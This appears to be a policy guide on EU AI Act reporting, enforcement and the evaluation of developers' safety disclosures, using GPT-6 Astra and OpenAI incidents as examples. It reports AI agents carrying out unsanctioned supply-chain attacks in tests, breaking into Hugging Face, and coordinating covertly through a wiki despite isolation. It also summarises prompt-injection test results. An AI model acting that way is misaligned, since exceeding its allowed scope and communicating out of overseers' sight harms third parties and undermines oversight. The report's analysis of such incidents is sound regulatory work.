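### Two contradictory results for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The task did not call for these attacks, and their targets were out of scope. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, as in the July tests,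 but this time the targets were simulated.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a very different impression. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within scope on one kind of task and not on another. A customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would conclude that Astra was much safer than Sol at staying within scope, while one who saw only AISI's would conclude the opposite. Neither test measures how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use.

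Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI disclosed unfavourable findings from independent evaluations, including simulated supply-chain attacks, in the system card but omitted them from the launch announcement. Customers are probably more likely to read the announcement than the system card, so OpenAI should have mentioned the outside findings there, next to its own 0% result.

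### When a signatory must update its Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds are:

- one of the conditions that the signatory said would undo its justification has occurred
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer
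- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate

AISI's findings on Astra could fall under the last of these. If OpenAI's Model Report relied on the company's own 0% result to argue that Astra stays within scope, a 29.2% rate in another test would be a reason to reconsider that argument.

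Because the Code also mentions incidents with similar models, one company's failure can oblige another to reassess its own risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems.

The deadline depends on the reason for the update. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available on the market. In other cases, it should complete the update within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for it. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. It can take up to 15 more business days if it qualifies for the extension that applies to first reports. The five days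 start only when the signatory has given its internal approvals, so a slow approval process delays access.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the flagship in the earlier example goes on sale on 1 March 2027, the first such update is due by 1 September. The signatory can skip it if:

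- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report
- it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified

Few flagship models will qualify for the first exception, because developers often give a model new tools within six months of its release. Each update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and a date.

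### Whether system cards keep pace

Measure 10.2 also covers updates to the public summary, but again only where publication is necessary, and it sets no deadline. Outsiders can see when a company revises a system card but not when it updates the confidential Model Report, so they can't tell whether the two change together.

OpenAI revises the system card for Astra and keeps a dated log of the changes. On 9 September, six days after release, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That caution applies to the 0% result in the launch announcement. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration in its tests, and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

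On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Continuous operation is probably a material change in how people use the model, so it could also call for an updated Model Report. The log runs to 29 September but has no entry on AISI's post of 28 September. One day was too short for a considered response, but a reader who relied on the card alone would not have learned of the new result.

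This log is a better record than a card that never changes or one that a company rewrites without notice. But it covers one card from one company, and OpenAI decides which events to record. A developer could make its card more useful by logging each Model Report update and noting whether its view of the risk had changed.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm.

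| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

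These are calendar days, so a company that learns of a breach on a Friday must report it by Wednesday. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. To reduce this problem, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check sources such as news reports, police reports and social media for incidents, and to make it easier for customers and others to report them.

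The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the material that shows its involvement. It also describes what the company has done in response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it does not yet know. Until the incident is resolved, it sends an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses.

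The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, which must keep them confidential under Article 78. Commitment 9 does not expressly require the signatory to tell the victim or the public, although other laws might. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

### What the public and the AI Office learned about Hugging Face

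The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of these deadlines so far. It began on 9 July, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, according to Hardwareluxx. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI wrote that it had discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this publicly on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

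A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent the AI Office a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

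| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | What the Code required |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | No report from OpenAI unless it already knew or suspected its models' involvement |
| 20 July | Nothing new | The five-day period starts, on OpenAI's account |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models as the cause | The initial report is not yet due |
| 25 July | Nothing new | Initial report due |
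| About 18 August | Nothing required | Update due if the incident is unresolved |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | No deadline for public reports |

If the dates are right, OpenAI notified the AI Office within about a day of its discovery, well inside the five-day limit. The Commission gave no details of the notification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained everything an initial report must include.

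The public had to wait longer for a full account, until the reports of 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI first named its models. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) had contrasted the two companies' disclosures at the end of July. METR's investigation was important because it gave readers an account from outside the company responsible. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

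### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had intended its test to stay in an isolated environment. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

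OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more advanced model that it had not yet released. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* (2026), by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. This is a strong answer to Küsters in Sol's case, since the exemption concerns the period before a model goes on the market, but it leaves open whether the exemption covers the unreleased model.

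Herbosch and Hannes Bastians also conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable, but they warn that future ones may not be. An attack involving only an unreleased model would be the obvious hard case. OpenAI would still have been committed to reporting it under the Code, because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, expressly including development before release. A developer that had not signed could rely on the exemption in the Act.

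### Incidents without a formal report

Whether OpenAI had to report its other incidents depends on what counts as "serious". In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).

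Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) presents that report as being about this case. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman did not name the incident in his quoted remarks and declined to say when the report arrived, so he may have meant the report about Hugging Face.

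Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI's position is defensible if the agents did no serious harm, because the Code does not require a separate report for every near miss. But a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, and a signatory should include any connected near misses when it later reports a serious incident. Thousands of agents sharing answers on someone else's website in May and June would be relevant to an investigation of agents that communicated during an attack in July.

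## Answering the AI Office when it checks

The AI Office can act without waiting for a provider to report a problem. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines. It may act on something in a Model Report or on a tip. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, people who work with providers can report suspected breaches through a secure whistleblower tool, which an outside tester could probably use too. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. For example, a software company could complain there if it never received proper documentation of a model's limitations.

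### Talks before formal steps

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the provider. It held technical compliance dialogues for a year before it gained its formal powers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them a "first tool of choice" that the Office will keep using, perhaps more intensively. The Office may use those powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

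The Act also provides for a structured dialogue before each formal step. The AI Office can skip it, and providers have no express duty to take part. Taking part is usually sensible because a provider that explains its internal tests and safeguards well may avoid having to hand over the model.

The talks still carry some legal risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the conduct it is investigating. The regulation, which sets out the detailed procedures, has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission might also fine a provider for misleading it during the talks, because the European Commission's *Article 101* covers incorrect, incomplete or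 misleading information without clearly limiting this to answers to formal requests.

### What a request for information can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. For a disputed test result, that could include the raw transcripts, the contract with an external evaluator or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The Commission must state in its request the legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

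The Act sets no standard deadline for answering. A provider that wants more time must ask before its deadline expires and give reasons. It can answer through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible for what they send. It should leave a few days for technical faults, because the Commission treats a file as not received if it cannot open the file or verify the signature. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem.

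The AI Office can compare a provider's answer with the documents it already has. The European Commission requires providers to submit notifications, incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports through a secure platform called EU SEND. If a provider reported four weeks of external cyber testing in its Model Report but only two in its answer, the Office will probably ask why.

Providers can easily give incomplete answers. Suppose the Commission asks what external evaluators recommended before a release and how the provider responded. An answer that lists the eight recommendations the provider followed but omits the two it rejected is incomplete. If the provider left those two out intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it, even if it was right to reject them.

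### The first requests, in August 2026

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because on 26 August Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests.

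The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of general-purpose models must answer them. Under Article 91, which has no separate category of simple requests, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. A different rule applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Mondaq, providers do not have to answer a simple request about those systems, although the Commission can fine them for an incorrect or misleading reply. A provider of a general-purpose model that misunderstood the title might ask for a smaller fine, but the argument would be weak if the request mentioned the fines, as Article 91 requires.

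Mondaq describes two sets of requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* provides some of the details of the safety questions.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | They include developers of some of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal compliance dialogues |
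| Main questions | How the company prevents people or other AI systems from stealing the model; what access it offers external evaluators; how it follows up their safety recommendations; how it monitors use after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules; a detailed summary of its training data |
| Who could check the answer without the AI Office | Mostly nobody outside the company except its evaluators | Anyone, once the company publishes the summary |

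It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while Borak gives it for all the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, so the AI Office may have sent one common set of questions and added others for the most advanced developers. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch identified OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

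The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a document the Act requires them to publish. The safety requests were more searching because they covered conduct that outsiders rarely see. The question about evaluators' recommendations goes beyond the wording of Article 55, which does not mention external evaluators or oblige a provider to follow their advice. But the answer could show whether external testing changes anything. If a developer gives evaluators good access and then rejects every recommendation without a reason, the testing has done little to reduce risk.

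Providers can prepare for both questions about evaluators by keeping a register during testing. The register should record what access the evaluator asked for, what it received, when and for how long. It should also record the provider's decision on each recommendation, the reason and any change to the model or its safeguards. The provider should show the access record to the evaluator before sending it to the AI Office, since a signatory's evaluators may have described their access to the Office directly.

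### What followed the first requests

By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Chinese companies had also received requests. Arab48 stresses that a request does not establish an infringement.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission was advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Its advice on timing could have a large effect, because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example.

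Virkkunen also told reporters that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she thought such claims might be marketing. This is stricter than the Act, which lets a provider release a model with dangerous capabilities if it assesses and mitigates the risks. If developers expected the AI Office to share her view, they would have a reason to describe alarming test results more mildly. The Office could prevent this by stating that it will not treat a candid risk rating as an admission that the model is unfit for sale.

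Mätzler, writing in December, concluded from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. In his view, it also expects them to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. He had found supervision very cooperative before August.

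### When the Commission tests the model itself

Until August 2026, EU officials could test frontier models only if developers let them. Virkkunen had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The second ground does not require the Office to request information first, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually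 Have?* describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. If the panel warned that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, the Office could begin testing once it had consulted the Board.

The provider must then give the Commission the access it has requested. Under the implementing regulation, this can include:

- an API, source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
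- tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

The Commission's decision must specify the type of access and the deadline, and can set minimum speeds. A provider told to give access to the weights therefore could not offer its public chatbot instead. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to keep the evaluation confidential.

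On paper, these powers go further than METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, which generally excludes information about model architecture, but the AI Office may lack the staff to use them fully. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 also have to read Model Reports and incident reports. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. The European Commission has also invited tenders for technical help with AI safety, including one lot on evaluating AI agents.

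The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or it can directly appoint members of the 60-person scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

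Those contracts could be a problem for the most experienced testers. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have worked with the developers whose models the Commission would want to test. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission would have to justify choosing, for example, a firm that had tested the same model for its developer six months earlier. University researchers may have fewer such ties but less experience with unreleased models. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

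Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI companies, which Martino Lena reported, would go further. Article 92 lets the Commission demand employee-level access, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. It does not provide for permanent teams, so the Commission would probably need new legislation or the companies' consent to place them. A team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, in each of seven companies would require 42 staff, more than the AI Office has working on AI safety.

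### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act and fine a provider that refuses. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by completing its technical documentation, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level, it can also request safety mitigations.

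On its face, Article 93 sets a stricter condition for the Commission to demand a new safeguard than to demand a withdrawal, which does not expressly depend on an evaluation. However, every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court if it had never tested the model and a filter would have solved the problem.

The Commission has far more influence over downloadable models before release than after, because a provider cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

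The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures can include stopping a model from reaching the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight. A provider might challenge such an order, because Article 101 authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

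The provider of a model with systemic risk can sometimes avoid an order by offering mitigation measures during the structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those measures binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if the provider fails to implement the measures, if it closed them based on misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

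### Fines and how the Commission calculates the limit

The Commission can fine a provider for any of four kinds of conduct, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

| Conduct | Example |
|---|---|
| Breaching the Act's rules for model providers | Releasing a model with systemic risk without adversarial testing |
| Not answering a request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Leaving a critical report out of an answer that should include all external reports |
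| Not complying with a measure under Article 93 | Keeping a model on sale after an order to withdraw it |
| Not giving access for an evaluation | Refusing to provide the weights that the Commission's decision specifies |

A company can therefore face a fine for a misleading answer even if its model is safe. A company that fully and honestly discloses a breach can still face a fine for it, but concealing the breach would expose the company to a second fine.

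The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion can therefore be fined up to €900 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

These are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so a small company that made one careless mistake should pay much less than €15 million. For a very large company, even the maximum is only about eleven days' revenue, and losing the European market for a few months may worry it more. The limit is also based on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's turnover tripled from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, a fine imposed during that year could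 not exceed €300 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, which might include an external evaluator's report. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed, and normally only named outside lawyers and experts see the full versions. An evaluator that voluntarily sends material to the Commission accepts that the provider's side may gain access to it. If the Commission asks which parts are confidential, the evaluator should answer in time, or the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

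The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend that limit. Developers should therefore keep test transcripts and correspondence with evaluators for at least ten years.

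### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code does not exempt a provider from any of these powers, because Articles 91 to 93 make no distinction between signatories and other providers. In August, the Commission sent requests to companies that had taken part in a year of dialogue and to some that had not. cash.ch reports that the Commission asked OpenAI, a signatory, for information.

Signing the Code of Practice changes what the AI Office needs to ask a provider. A signatory should already have sent its Framework and Model Reports, so the Office can ask about gaps in them and check specific claims, such as how long external evaluators had access. The Office has no such reports from a non-signatory like Meta, so it would have to start by asking how the company meets Article 55.

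The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 does not specify that they reduce it. A signatory that followed the Code carefully and made an honest mistake has a good case for a lower fine. A signatory that ignored its commitments may get no benefit, and the Commission could argue that the developer knew what was expected.

The Commission can fine four kinds of conduct, and breaking the Code is not in itself one of them. To fine a signatory that wrongly decided not to publish a summary of its Model Report, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also breached the Act, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. If the provider promised during a structured dialogue to publish a warning that would help hospitals protect themselves, the Commission could also use Article 93 to make that promise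 binding and enforceable.

### How the Commission is interpreting the Code

Much of the Code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the AI Office has to interpret before it can judge whether a signatory has complied. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, shows one way of doing this. It examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

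Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and describe the allocation in its Framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification.

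The study interprets the rule by looking first at the ordinary meaning of its words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at its purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and effet utile (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It compares the resulting interpretation with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into priorities and a detailed checklist. Companies can use the checklist to find gaps in their own arrangements, although the study cannot bind the courts.

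A company could use the same division of responsibilities to answer a request for information. The manager who owns the cyber risk could draft the answer about cyber tests, and the people responsible for assurance could check it against the original records. The board members who oversee risk could then ask about anything the draft left out. This would take longer than having the legal department reply, but lawyers may not know that an evaluator asked for deeper access and was refused.

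The study's method could also help with the Code's rules on testing and publication. For example, Measure 3.5 requires access for an "adequate number" of independent evaluators after release. The ordinary meaning gives no figure, but the surrounding text requires qualified evaluators, and the purpose is to find risks that the company missed. One biologist would hardly be adequate for a model that also carries serious cyber risks. Proportionality would limit the number for a small provider, while effet utile would rule out a programme that admitted only one evaluator a year.

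## Judging whether a published disclosure is good enough

The AI Office can demand the records behind a test result, but customers, researchers and journalists usually have only what the developer published. They can still learn a lot from it if they check one result at a time.

### Seven questions about a test result

The first step is to identify exactly what the disclosure claims. A single test can support the claim that attackers succeeded less often against Astra than against Sol in that test, but not that Astra is safer than Sol.

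The next thing to check is which test the claim is based on, because a benchmark's name is often not enough to identify it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The paper traces that score to the model's accuracy on the advanced maths part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. Another developer's "MATH" score might cover different questions.

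The reader should then check which version of the model the developer tested. It may have been an early version, a helpful-only version or the finished product with all its safeguards, and all three can have the same name.

The fourth question is about elicitation. For a capability test, the reader needs to know what tools, time and computing power the model had. For a safeguard test, the equivalent is how skilled the attackers were and how many attempts they made.

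The threshold is the score that would have changed the developer's decision. It is worth much less if the developer chose it after seeing the result.

It also matters whether anyone outside the company ran or repeated the test, and whether they were free to publish what they found. A label such as AAL-1 would let readers judge this more quickly, but few documents have one.

Omissions are the hardest to find. A reader can compare the document with the developer's previous system card to see whether any tests have disappeared, and check whether each of the Code's four specified risks has a result. It is also worth checking whether the test questions were in the model's training data, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap.

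For chemical and biological tests, the STREAM criteria provide a longer checklist.

### The questions applied to one of Astra's results

The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes the result of Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection. A business might want to use this result to decide whether to let an agent built on Astra handle its email and pay its invoices.

| Question | Answer | What the business should make of it |
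|---|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | It concerns hidden instructions, not users who try to jailbreak the model |
| Test | 1,810 selected attacks meant to make the model steal data, destroy files or spend money | These harms are relevant to the agent, but the result depends on how Gray Swan selected the attacks |
| Version | Astra, with Sol for comparison | The business should confirm that its own product has the same safeguards as the tested version |
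| Elicitation | 15 attempts | A patient attacker can send more than 15 emails |
| Threshold | The business has to set its own | An acceptable rate depends on what the agent is allowed to do |
| External check | Gray Swan ran the test and OpenAI published the result | This is better evidence than a developer's own test, but OpenAI chose to include it |
| Left out | An average does not show which attacks worked | The business should ask OpenAI for a breakdown |

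The last row matters because a low success rate can become high when an attacker makes more attempts. If all the harmful behaviours were equally easy to cause and the attempts were independent, a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would imply about a 0.6% chance of success per attempt. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then succeed about 45% of the time.

But suppose the test covered ten behaviours, and attackers caused one of them 85% of the time and never caused the other nine. The average would still be 8.5%, and after 100 attempts it would rise only to about 10%. The business could easily deal with this case by blocking that one behaviour or requiring a person to approve it, whereas in the first case it would have no single weakness to fix.

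Comparing Astra with other companies' models gives the business some idea of what is achievable. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of test results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The tracker may use different attacks from the test in Astra's card, so these figures are only a rough guide. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a business using the newer model would need a newer result.

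Gray Swan's result therefore shows that Astra resists these attacks much better than Sol, but it does not on its own justify letting the agent pay invoices without a person's approval.

### Five attempts to score developers

Few readers have time to do this for every result, so many rely on published ratings. The main ones measure quite different things.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. Its Summer edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. Seven experts graded each company in each area, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and no other company received more than a D+.

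The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a score. The index also mixes disclosure with other matters, such as military contracts. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and Mistral considers the method unsuited to how it develops models. Companies that ignore the survey may get lower grades because the experts know less about them. This is partly fair when judging disclosure, since a company that answers no questions is less open, but it makes the overall grade a less reliable measure of how safely the company works. The index itself is a more reliable source for the ranks than NDTV's story, which at one point swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai.

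*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the rating from December 2025, covers only written promises. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so the researchers argue that higher scores are feasible now.

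The researchers publish their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, which makes this the easiest of the ratings to check. They concede that the scoring is partly subjective and that it records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, and other experts might have chosen different criteria.

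Only 14 of the 100 indicators in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, cover capabilities, risks and safeguards, including the tests of each. Many of the others concern training data, energy use and customers. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore does not show that IBM reports its safety tests better than Anthropic does.

Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates with the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled the information themselves and may have missed some of it.

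Reuel and colleagues rate individual results instead of companies. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with each. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail that another researcher would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, 16.6% of the outsiders' reports included the settings needed to repeat it, and none of the developers' reports did.

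These figures come from an automated system that combines existing databases, so a detail may count as missing even though the developer published it elsewhere. Readers also learn little from a benchmark score about red teaming or uplift studies, which often matter more for severe risks. Still, the gap between developers and outsiders is striking, because both were reporting on the same tests.

The fifth attempt tests the models directly and ignores what companies publish. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks. It rewords each item in several ways, places it in a realistic scenario, and scores the answers of 18 models. Readers can see each model's average score or its worst-case score, which counts only the worst answer to each item. Worst-case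 scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores.

The dashboard has some weaknesses of its own:

- Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded many of the answers, and those two companies came first and second. The models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which makes a large bias less likely.
- A human reviewer judged that only 67% of the rewritten manipulation items still tested the same harm, compared with 83% overall.
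- Anthropic's score comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, not its most capable models, and Meta's comes from two Llama models, both from before the Code.
- In a survey of 21 users, only ten reported understanding what the scores do not represent.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. The dashboard ranks come from its overview of companies.

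| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing | Transparency Index | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | B+ | Middle group | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | B- | Middle group | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | B- | Middle group | 5th |
| Meta | 4th | D+ | Middle group | 7th |
| Z.ai | 5th | D | Not scored | 4th |
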